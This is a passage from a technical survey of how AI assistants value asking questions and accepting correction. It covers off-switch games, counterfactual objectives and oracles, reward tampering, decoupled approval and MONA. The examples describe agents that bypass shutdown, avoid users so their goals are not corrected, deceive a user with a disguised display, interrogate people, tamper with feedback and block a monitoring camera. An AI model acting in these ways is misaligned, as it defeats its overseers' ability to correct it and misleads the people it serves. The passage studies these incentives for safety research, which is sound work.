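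Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case in which the reward function itself is wrong. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky plan whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, and the person's orders, including an order to shut down, have no value to it as information. In the 5 percent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which makes their expected payoff from the whole game negative however well they play.

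The theorems about deference don't apply here, because they assume that the robot correctly infers what the person wants. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but only while the robot can't avoid situations where the person can give that order. Passing the trial period doesn't guarantee that the robot will act well afterward. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one and gives both the same label. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and performs the worse action from then on. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

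In later work, Carey and Everitt list four conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to. The agent's observations must determine the hidden facts that the human's utility depends on, the agent must control whether it shuts down, the human must never request a needless shutdown, and the agent must know what the human has observed. These conditions are demanding, and an agent that met them would have little left to learn from an instruction to shut down.

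Misreading why people act can also make an agent hard to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. The person's next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go equally well at the side or on top for the second. A robot that assumes the person is only building, not communicating, treats a block at the side as two-to-one evidence for the first shape. If it initially gave that shape a probability of 0.25, it raises the probability to 0.4 and still completes the second shape. When the initial probability is below one third, the person cannot prevent this with the next block.

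A spoken reply that was right nine times in ten would have raised the same robot's belief from 0.25 to 0.75. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome the limit without speech by having the robot assume that the person chose each placement as a signal, with the robot's response in mind. They prove that in a certain class of games, this lets the robot identify the goal in one step, whatever it believed at first.

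### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this restriction and find that a robot may then bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal. In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

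| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running legacy code immediately and waiting for approval only when the code is modern. Waiting with legacy code would leave the decision to the person, who can't tell which type of code it is.

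Asking a question would help more than waiting. If the assistant could ask for the version number and decide for itself, it would run the code only in the two favourable cases and average 2, so the question adds 0.25 to the best plan without it. The average would also be 2 if the assistant told the person the code type and the person decided. This fits a general result in the paper. If the person can communicate everything they have observed, some optimal plan has the assistant never defer, and if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, some optimal plan has it always defer.

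Garber and colleagues also prove that when both sides play optimally, better observations for either never lower their expected payoff. But better observations can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, which the assistant achieves by waiting less often.

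Sometimes the assistant's best action is to withhold information from the person. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person choosing a software package from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system but has no way to say so, so it removes the others from the list. The removal by itself destroys information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when what the person can infer from the assistant's policy is included. They present the theorem as extending to two-party cooperation the result that information never has negative value.

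The theorem assumes that the person plays optimally. A person who is more likely to err when the options are close in value can gain from knowing less. In another of their examples, one of two command flags is better by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page reveals the exact difference, while a short summary reveals only which flag is better, so the expected difference is 4. Under a standard model of noisy choice, the person averages about 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual.

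### When wanting to know does harm

Claim 4 limits what a direct learner wants from people's data, but not how the agent gets it. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. In the running example, suppose an interrogation would make the reply fully reliable. It would be worth 1 point more than the neutral question, so the assistant would choose it whenever the objective subtracted less than 1 point for the added distress. If the right version were worth 10,000 points instead of 10, the difference would be 1,000 points.

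An assistant can also seek information covertly. Emmons and colleagues describe a person choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and very little about its brand. Only ordinary computers are available, so if the assistant displayed them honestly, her choice would reveal only her taste in brands. The assistant fully shares her goals, but it deceives her by making one computer look like a graphics computer, so that it can use what her choice reveals to schedule later work for her better.

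One reply is that such harms belong in the score. A direct learner aims at what the person wants, and most people don't want to be interrogated or tricked, so an agent with a reasonable prior would count this against the plan. Designers can also set an explicit penalty for asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train an assistant that receives the numerical penalty for a clarifying question as part of its input. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help the same person over several days, describes a milder problem called over-asking, where accuracy improves mainly through excessive clarification. A penalty would address that problem.

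A penalty protects people only if it is at least as large as the real harm at the stakes involved and also applies to covert methods. Penalizing only honest questions would make the disguised display more attractive. Emmons and colleagues consider cases where the assistant faces many decisions and asking about each would be cumbersome. They prove that, with free and unlimited communication in both directions, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if the person takes everything at face value. Letting only the assistant send messages isn't enough, because it lacks the person's answer.

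People can also provide information without being asked. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, model assistance games in which the user can correct the assistant after it acts, and find that asking first often brings no benefit when the penalty for a correction is small. Suppose the person in the running example can always exchange a wrong version, and each exchange loses 2 points. Delivering A at once then brings 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2 points, and asking first brings 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. Asking first is better only if an exchange loses more than about 3.3 points. This removes much of the reason for intrusive questions, but only where mistakes are reversible.

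If no penalty seems large enough, designers could rank a prohibition above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can secure every standard requirement of corrigibility across a broad class of problems, and proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task. Designers could include a ban on coercive questioning among these objectives, which no amount of useful information would outweigh, but they would still have to define coercion.

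Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping a way to stop the learning. They would build the agent to plan as if its learning process will not change, so that it gains nothing by resisting changes to it. If the agent's curiosity becomes a problem, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent then has nothing left to learn about its goal, so it no longer has a reason to interrogate people about it, or even to ask.

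## Objectives defined by what the human would have said under a default policy

A direct learner can't check its designers' account of how people's replies relate to their intentions. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a default policy and defining the agent's goal as whatever the human would have said if the agent had followed that policy.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that contains a reward function. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the target is uninfluenceable because it has already been written. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that reward itself. But they could tell it to maximise the reward that people would have written in an hour's time if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its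 own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what people would have written if the agent had stayed off.

The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For each environment μ that the agent might be in, one works out which histories h the default policy π would lead to, and which reward functions R the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

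This formula doesn't include the agent's real actions, so they matter only as a way to find out about μ. In the earlier chess example, an agent swapped its two possible rewards before a coin toss so it could lose on purpose. If the default policy leaves the rewards alone, the target depends only on the coin, and the agent has no reason to make the swap.

### The twin network

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw this objective as a twin network, a causal diagram of two versions of events. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one by duplicating the causal model, cutting the arrows into the copied action, and setting that action to the value of interest. The two halves share background factors, so both describe the same person on the same day.

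In the running example, the actual half contains the assistant's real choice of whether to ask, the real reply and the delivery. In the other half, the assistant follows the default policy and the person gives a default reply. The person's preference and any tendency to misspeak affect both replies. The score depends on the actual delivery and the default reply, and nothing the assistant does affects the default reply.

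In Everitt and colleagues' version, people's feedback updates the agent's reward function. As with direct learning, an update can help the agent only by informing its later actions. They conclude in Claim 5 that the agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about its default counterpart. This claim rests on much the same three assumptions as Claim 4, the parallel result for direct learning.

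Under direct learning, the robot that mistakenly collects rocks goes to the user to get the correction. Suppose its goal is instead defined by what the user would have said if the robot had followed a default policy of going to the user and staying there. If the robot has already learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds without making the visit.

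### A default policy that asks

The figures for the running example follow from these definitions. Suppose the default policy asks the neutral question, and the assistant scores 10 for delivering the version the person would have named in reply. The person would say "A" with probability 0.58, so delivering A without asking scores 5.8 on average.

If the assistant actually asks the neutral question, the reply it hears is the default reply. This follows from a rule in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) that two copies of a variable are the same variable if they have the same mechanism and background factors and their other causes take the same values. The assistant can then match the target every time and score 10. Asking is worth 4.2 points, or 3.2 after the 1-point penalty for asking.

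This is more than the 3 that the same question was worth when the score depended on the person's preference, because the target now includes the person's mistakes. An assistant that follows the reply is still wrong about the preference one time in ten, but the objective doesn't count this as an error. The objective can therefore lead the assistant to ask too often. If asking cost 3.5, the assistant would expect 6.5 from asking and 5.8 from silence, so it would ask. Asking would yield 5.5 and silence 6 if the score depended on the person's preference.

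The assistant also has no reason to correct the person's mistakes. Showing a preview of both versions would make the reply fully reliable about the preference, but that reply would match the default reply only nine times in ten. After the fee and the half point for the preview, the assistant would expect 7.5, against 9 from the plain question. A direct learner would show the preview. By the same calculation, this assistant would learn less from an interrogation that forced out the truth than from the neutral question.

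A leading question that always gets the answer "A" reveals nothing about the default reply, so it scores 4.8. Claim 5's assumptions still matter, because in the variant where a reply of "A" releases extra funds, the leading question is the better plan if the funds are worth more than 10 points.

### The default in the goal and in the observations

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues also use a default policy, but when the reply is delicate, they replace the real reply with the default one in what the assistant expects to observe. The assistant then plans as if it will hear the reply whether or not it asks. The counterfactual objective changes only the goal, and the information link into the delivery still comes from the actual reply, so the assistant has to ask to hear it.

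With a default policy that asks neutrally, there are four combinations:

| Goal | Reply the assistant expects to observe | Score if it asks | Score if it stays silent | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match the preference | actual | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| match the preference | default | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| match the default reply | actual | 9 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| match the default reply | default | 9 | 10 | −1 |

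The question loses its value whenever the default reply goes into the observations, whichever goal the assistant has.

### A default policy that never asks

If the default policy is to stay silent, there is no default reply, and the designers have to base the target on something else. Suppose they use an earlier message in which the person named a version, and such messages name the right version nine times in ten. An assistant that has read the message can match the target without asking, so asking is worth −1, even if the person has since changed their mind.

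If the assistant can't open the message, asking a question is useful because the reply is evidence of what the message says. If the person's mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, the reply to the neutral question matches the message with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Following the reply scores 8.2 before the fee, and guessing scores 5.8, so the question is worth 2.4, or 1.4 after the fee. The assistant would do better to ask what the message said, which is worth the full 4.2 before the fee if the person remembers.

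With no earlier message, the designers might give the two versions equal weight. Every delivery then scores 5, and no answer could change that. In this case, a default policy of doing nothing removes the assistant's reason to find out what the person wants, even though it may look like the most cautious choice.

### Inferring the default reply from a different question

An assistant that hasn't asked exactly what the default policy would have asked must infer the default reply from other evidence. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises the standard recipe, which is due to Judea Pearl:

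1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened.
2. Replace the actual action with the one of interest.
3. Predict the result using the same causal mechanisms.

Everitt and colleagues say the agent can learn to do this if the mechanisms are learnable and stable, meaning they work the same way in the actual and default worlds. If so, the designers don't have to supply the likelihood that a direct learner needs. However, knowing how often people give each reply isn't always enough.

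For example, suppose 58 percent of people say "A" to the neutral question and 79 percent say "A" to a mildly leading one. If the leading question only pushes people towards A, anyone who still says "B" would also have said "B" to the neutral question. The leading question is then worth 2.1 before the fee, half as much as the neutral one. But some people might say "B" because they dislike being led. The records can't rule this out, because anyone who answers both wordings has already heard one before answering the second. The two percentages are therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 2.1. Researchers often report such bounds when data and causal assumptions don't determine a single answer.

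Deciding which background factors the two worlds share is similarly difficult. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) calls this a matter of imagination rather than science, with no right answer that holds in every context. If the default policy would have asked in the morning and the assistant asks in the afternoon, the person's preference is probably the same in both worlds, but a slip of the tongue might not be. If the slips are unrelated, the afternoon's reply is worth 2.4 instead of 4.2, for the same reason as the unreadable message.

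Some recent evidence suggests that such inference can work with language-model agents. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) tests ways of estimating what an agent would have reported if its user had asked for something else. The proposed method matched the true report best in 92 of 100 test cases, and a rival method with access to the real system did best in the other 8. Predicting what a person would have said may be harder than predicting an agent's report.

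### Running the default policy at random

Designers can also make the target observable by actually following the default policy in a small, random share of cases. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this method to stop an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, from manipulating the people who read its answers.

Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some future quantity, F. With a small probability, an "erasure" then hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be. The oracle's reward is

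I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy, such as −(F − o)². When people do read the answer, the oracle gets nothing, so it can't gain by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when people read the predictions.

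Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody would read it and anyone who has read it knows that is false. For the company above, the only prediction that would have come true after publication is 10.5. This is a serious defect in a forecast, but it matters less when the prediction defines a goal, because designers who want to know what a person would say without the agent's influence don't need the prediction to come true.

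The oracle's reward rule would not suit an assistant that asks questions, though, because an erasure hides everything the oracle produces. Nobody would hear a question in the cases that count towards the reward, so no reply could arrive in them. An assistant trained this way would value asking at −1. The designers would instead have to use the random cases to train a model of how people answer the default question, then score the assistant in ordinary cases against the model's estimate of the default reply. Asking would regain its value, but manipulation might also become valuable if the model treated replies to leading questions as replies to neutral ones.

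In Paul Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop*, a system that needs human feedback flips a biased coin and consults a person only if it lands heads, perhaps once in 100,000 decisions. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted, so the person can take a long time to reply without delaying it. Christiano argues against lowering the rate to zero because people would forget how to do the job and the predictor needs data.

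An assistant that predicts well does not need to ask most questions. If it can guess the default reply with probability q, asking is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 1. This is 3.2 when q is 0.58 and zero when q is 0.9. Above 0.9, the assistant has no reason of its own to ask, so it asks only when the coin lands heads.

The method works only for defaults that designers can carry out. Rubi and Johannes, in a post about how oracles generalise from their training, point out that designers can hide an answer at random but can't randomly create a world in which oracles are impossible. In a world that only lacks this oracle, people might build another and ask it the same thing. Hidden answers can also leak, because operators who don't get an answer may rephrase the question and try again. The outcome used for training then reflects a prediction that somebody read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out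 putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been erased.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* also requires that the oracle have no influence on the data used to grade it. For the assistant, this means the person must receive the default question before any leading question or sales pitch.

### The gridworld experiments

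Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual construction on the robot that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default policy was to walk east three times, which led the robot to its mother. The counterfactual robot's goal was therefore whatever its mother would say, whether or not it visited her. The standard robot instead adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first.

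Both robots learned by Q-learning, a method that uses trial and error to estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation. They acted at random 10 percent of the time while learning, and each attempt lasted at most ten steps. The results were averaged over 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The table shows the rewards for the best policies, with the true score based on the mother's answer.

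| What the robot believes | Counterfactual robot | Standard robot, by its own goal | Standard robot, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The parents agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the counterfactual robot knows what its mother would say, it goes straight to the money or the stethoscope. When it doesn't know and the parents may disagree, it asks her, although the father is nearer. When it doesn't know but the parents always agree, it asks the father, because he is nearer and his answer reveals hers.

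Calculated from the same rewards, the value of asking for the counterfactual robot is −0.2 in the first two rows, 0.1 in the third and 0.3 in the last. This range is much narrower than the standard robot's because a question can inform the counterfactual robot but can't change its goal.

The counterfactual robot's true scores are higher partly because the researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct goal for both robots. The experiments show that in a grid of twelve squares, where the robot's model of its parents is correct, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the policies the theory predicts. They don't test whether an agent could work out what a real person would have said.

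### Corrections that the default would not have produced

Everitt and colleagues warn that, because the objective does not depend on what people actually say, the agent may ignore a correction that the human would not have made under the default policy.

Suppose the assistant asks the neutral question, hears "A" and shows the person a draft of version A. On seeing it, the person realises that they misspoke and asks for B. The default policy would have asked the question but never shown a draft, so the default reply is still "A". Delivering A therefore scores 10 and B scores 0. The assistant delivers A, even though it understands that the person now wants B.

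A similar problem arises when the target is a person's preferences instead of their words. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers an objective that judges each outcome by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI system had done nothing. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so the objective has the assistant push him into poetry and keep him there. The objective ignores his later complaints because he would never have made them if the assistant had done nothing. The paper adds that an assistant with this kind of objective would not try to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which is a large part of what a teacher or therapist does.

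The designers could choose a default policy that shows a draft and waits for objections. The target would then include the correction to B, and the assistant would have a reason to show the draft and listen to the response. But the target would also include any effect the draft had on the person's opinion, so the designers would have to make sure that the default policy's draft was not written to persuade.

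## Agents that plan as if no later decision will use the answer

A question can also lose its value when the agent knows the answer would be informative but plans as if it will ignore that answer. In the running example, the neutral question is worth 3 only because the assistant delivers B after hearing "B". An assistant that plans to deliver A whatever it hears expects asking only to lose it the 1-point fee, so it expects 5 from asking and 6 from silence.

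### Ignoring future changes to the goal

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe agents that plan this way, judging their plans at every step by the reward function they have now, even though people may replace it later. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described programs able to rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. If the current function scores the whole plan, rewriting tomorrow's function doesn't directly raise the plan's score.

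The drawback is that these agents can undo their own work. A robot rewarded for rocks might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is updated, take them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and distinguish agents that take it into account from those that ignore it. An agent that ignores it chooses each act as if it would control all its later acts, judge them by its present reward function, and never observe an update. When an update does arrive, the agent follows it.

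In the running example, suppose the assistant's present reward function gives 6 points for delivering A and 4 for delivering B, the averages before anyone has asked. The reply updates the function, so that after "B", for instance, A is worth 1.43 and B is worth 8.57. An assistant that ignores future updates plans to deliver A for 6 points whether or not it asks, so it calculates the value of asking as −1. If it did ask, it would follow the reply and average 8 points by the person's real preference.

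An objective that sets the reply by intervention gave the same 5 and 6, but an assistant with that objective would have ignored even a reply it had heard. The assistant here delivers B if the person happens to say "B", though it won't do anything to find out the answer. In the earlier case where one person in five sends a message unprompted and checking for messages loses half a point, this assistant expects 5.5 from checking and 6 from not checking, so it doesn't check.

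Questions about the world still have value to the agent, because it ignores only changes to its goal. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of two equally likely addresses to use, and a delivery to the wrong one scores 0. Delivering A without asking scores 3 on average, while asking for the address first scores 5, which is 6 for the delivery minus 1 for asking. The assistant would therefore ask for the address, even though it wouldn't ask what to deliver.

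### Protecting the present goal

An agent that anticipates updates has a stronger reason to avoid asking. It predicts that a reply of "B" would make it deliver B, which its present function scores at only 4 points. Its expected score from asking is 0.58 × 6 + 0.42 × 4 − 1 = 4.16. Even without the 1-point deduction for asking, a reply would lower its expected score from 6 to 5.16, so it would give up as much as 0.84 points to stop the person from volunteering one.

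| Assistant | Score if it asks | Score if it stays silent | Value of asking | Most it would give up to block a free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores future updates | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Anticipates updates, judges them by its present goal | 4.16 | 6 | −1.84 | 0.84 |
| Direct learner | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The direct learner also expects its view of the goal to change, but it treats the change as a correction and plans to use it.

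Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the robot's first reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The robot that anticipates updates avoids the user and collects rocks. The robot that ignores them neither avoids the user nor tampers with its reward function, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. This result depends on the user standing next to the robot's starting square. If the user stood in a far corner, this robot would have no reason to go there, but a direct learner would go.

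Everitt and colleagues say the choice between an agent that anticipates updates to its reward function and one that ignores them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may make this choice without noticing, because some variants of SARSA, a learning method that evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, may naturally anticipate updates, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. An agent that ignores updates won't ask about its goal on its own initiative, so its designers must arrange for people to speak up unprompted or build the question into a fixed routine.

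### Planners that expect to know everything soon

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of the world. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it after each observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. An optimal plan includes a question whenever the improvement in later decisions outweighs the delay.

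Finding an optimal plan can take far too much computation, so planners use approximations. One of the best known is QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It scores an act *a* under a belief *b* as

Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of doing *a* in state *s* and then acting optimally with the state in full view. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. The resulting estimate is never too low, since nobody does worse for seeing everything.

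Suppose the assistant can deliver now, ask, or wait one step without penalty. QMDP gives delivering A a score of 6. Asking scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the assistant expects to know the preference by the next step. But waiting scores 10 for the same reason, so the assistant waits, repeats the calculation with the same belief, and waits again. If it couldn't wait, it would ask, but a question about the weather with the same 1-point penalty would also score 9.

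*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) contrasts this assumption with another shortcut, which treats uncertainty about the state as fixed. A planner using that shortcut scores asking at 5 and silence at 6, like the assistant that ignores updates. Asking is worth −1 under both shortcuts, because QMDP assumes the agent will get the information whether or not it asks, and the other planner assumes the agent will never have it. An agent using QMDP may still learn things, but *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any such reduction in uncertainty incidental.

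QMDP is still used because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses it to plan for self-driving cars in real time. The planner samples a set of possible scenarios and treats each as a separate problem after the car's first action, so a processor can solve them all in parallel. Treating the scenarios as separate probably does less damage there than in the running example, because a car's sensors keep reporting whatever the car does, while the assistant hears nothing unless it asks.

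A planner with the right objective can still undervalue questions if it has little time to plan. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures and spends most of its effort on actions that look promising. Gathering information delays rewards, and its benefit appears only in simulations where the right sequence of actions follows. POMCP would value the information correctly if it had unlimited time, but with limited time it may neglect those futures and act too soon.

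### Dual control

In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum described control as dual when it both steers a system and reveals how the system works. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) uses this idea to separate two kinds of controller. A feedback controller uses each measurement after it arrives but chooses its actions as if no more were coming. A closed-loop controller also accounts for what it is likely to learn, so it may probe the system, accepting a loss now to act better later. In these terms, the assistant that ignores updates is a feedback controller for its own goal.

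Bar-Shalom and Tse compare several methods on a small problem with two control decisions. The controller tries to keep an upward-drifting quantity near zero, but doesn't know how strongly its control affects that quantity. In one of their seven cases, it doesn't even know the direction of the effect, and its best estimate of the effect is exactly zero, so applying control seems useless. But if the controller applies none, it learns nothing about the effect and is no better informed at the second decision.

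| Method | First control | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods that don't probe in this case | 0 | 24.10 |
| Dual control (approximate) | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best first control, found by simulation | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Two of the four methods that chose zero were designed to learn, so counting on future learning in some form doesn't guarantee that a controller will probe when it should. In the other six cases, every method pushed for other reasons and learned something by accident. Dual control had no consistent advantage in those cases and sometimes did worse than methods that took less account of future learning.

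The running example resembles the exceptional case, because the assistant learns nothing if it doesn't ask. If the person always stated their wishes without being asked, a feedback assistant would do just as well as one that planned for the reply. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem on when a controller can safely act as if its best estimates were exact. They tied this to the controller's actions having no effect on how much it learns. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) presents a counterexample and a more relaxed condition.

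### Rewarding one step at a time

Some designers deliberately make agents short-sighted. An agent that earns nothing from later steps has no reason to manipulate them now, but it also has no reason to ask a question, because asking lowers its reward now and the answer helps only later. Designers can restore useful foresight by having an overseer rate each act for its likely long-term effects and training the agent to maximise that immediate rating.

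*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that an act can still tamper with its own rating. Suppose pressing a button adds 100 to the next rating the agent sees. An agent rated on the acts it carries out will learn to press the button. The paper's remedy is to draw two acts independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and submits the other for a rating, and training applies the rating only to the submitted act. The extra 100 then goes to an act chosen independently of the button press. If tampering adds the same amount to every rating in a given state, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

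The test took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
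| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sightedness alone removed much of the tampering. Agents with ordinary approval corrupted the feedback when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can judge long-term effects well. The agent in this method consults its supervisor at every step only because the training procedure requires it, and it never weighs what the consultation is worth.

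MONA, a method that Farquhar and colleagues tried on language models, adds such approval to the reward for the current step. Their coding experiment has two steps, like asking and then delivering. The tests the model writes in the first step determine how it is judged in the second, much as the answer to a question can decide the goal. The reward for writing good tests was weighted only a tenth as heavily as the reward for passing them, so ordinary training favoured easy tests.

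In the MONA loan experiment, an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, while the ordinarily trained model did better. Switching only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but didn't change the MONA model's.

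A third experiment tests how accurate the approval has to be. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and each step loses 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first puts one block in front of the camera can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one block, as intended. With random errors added to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to succeed, but even with large errors, agents with some planning horizons solved the task without blocking the camera.

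### The overseer as judge of a question

In the running example, a MONA assistant asks only if the overseer's approval for asking exceeds their approval for silence by more than the 1-point fee. The overseer therefore has to calculate the value of information, which the assistant's objective leaves out. The table shows the derived results for four overseers, each of whom sets approval equal to the score they expect from the delivery.

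| Overseer's view | Approval for asking | Approval for silence | What the assistant does | Its real average | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies are right 90% of the time | 9 | 6 | asks | 8 | 8 |
| Replies are right 65% of the time | 6.5 | 6 | stays silent | 6 | 8 |
| "I would deliver A whatever the reply" | 6 | 6 | stays silent | 6 | 8 |
| Correct about replies, but unaware that the assistant is already 95% sure of A | 9 | 6 | asks | 8.5 | 9.5 |

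Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent follows an optimal policy if approval equals what an optimal policy would go on to earn. The overseer in the top row meets this condition. They also prove that an agent whose approval reflects how an expert would finish the task does at least as well as the expert. In the third row, that guarantees only a 6. The overseer has no use for the answer and so doesn't approve of the question, even though the assistant would have used it well.

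To judge a question, overseers need to know how uncertain the assistant is, how reliable the replies are, and whether a reply would change the delivery, but they don't need to know the answer. For routine questions, records of earlier jobs can supply much of this information. Judging a question is harder when the assistant has evidence the overseer hasn't seen, as in the bottom row. The assistant could explain its reasons, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting agents argue for their actions can make it easier for them to win approval for bad ones.

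If the overseer waits to see how a question turns out before approving it, the incentive to manipulate returns, as it did in the loan experiment when approval depended on a frozen model's decisions. Suppose the final score depends on what the person says, and a leading question makes them praise version A whether or not they like it. An overseer who rates the question by that final score will give it 10 and the neutral question 9. An overseer who predicts how useful the question will be can still approve a leading one by mistake, but the agent gains nothing from a trick the overseer doesn't value in advance.

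This arrangement also restrains an agent that would otherwise seek too much information. Unlike a direct learner, a MONA assistant gains nothing, when it chooses its question, from the extra accuracy that interrogating people would provide, so it interrogates them only if the overseer approves. The protection therefore depends on how well the overseer judges a single act.

The drawback is that the assistant won't learn to ask good questions whose point the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues compare this loss to losing AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would have given the move little approval. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones, which are also the most likely to think of useful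 questions that their overseers never would.

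## How language-model agents estimate the value of a question

A MONA overseer judges each question on the agent's behalf, but some recent language-model agents judge questions themselves. They run the calculation from decision theory before acting on a vague request. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs entirely on prompts, so it works with an existing model without extra training.

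### The calculation

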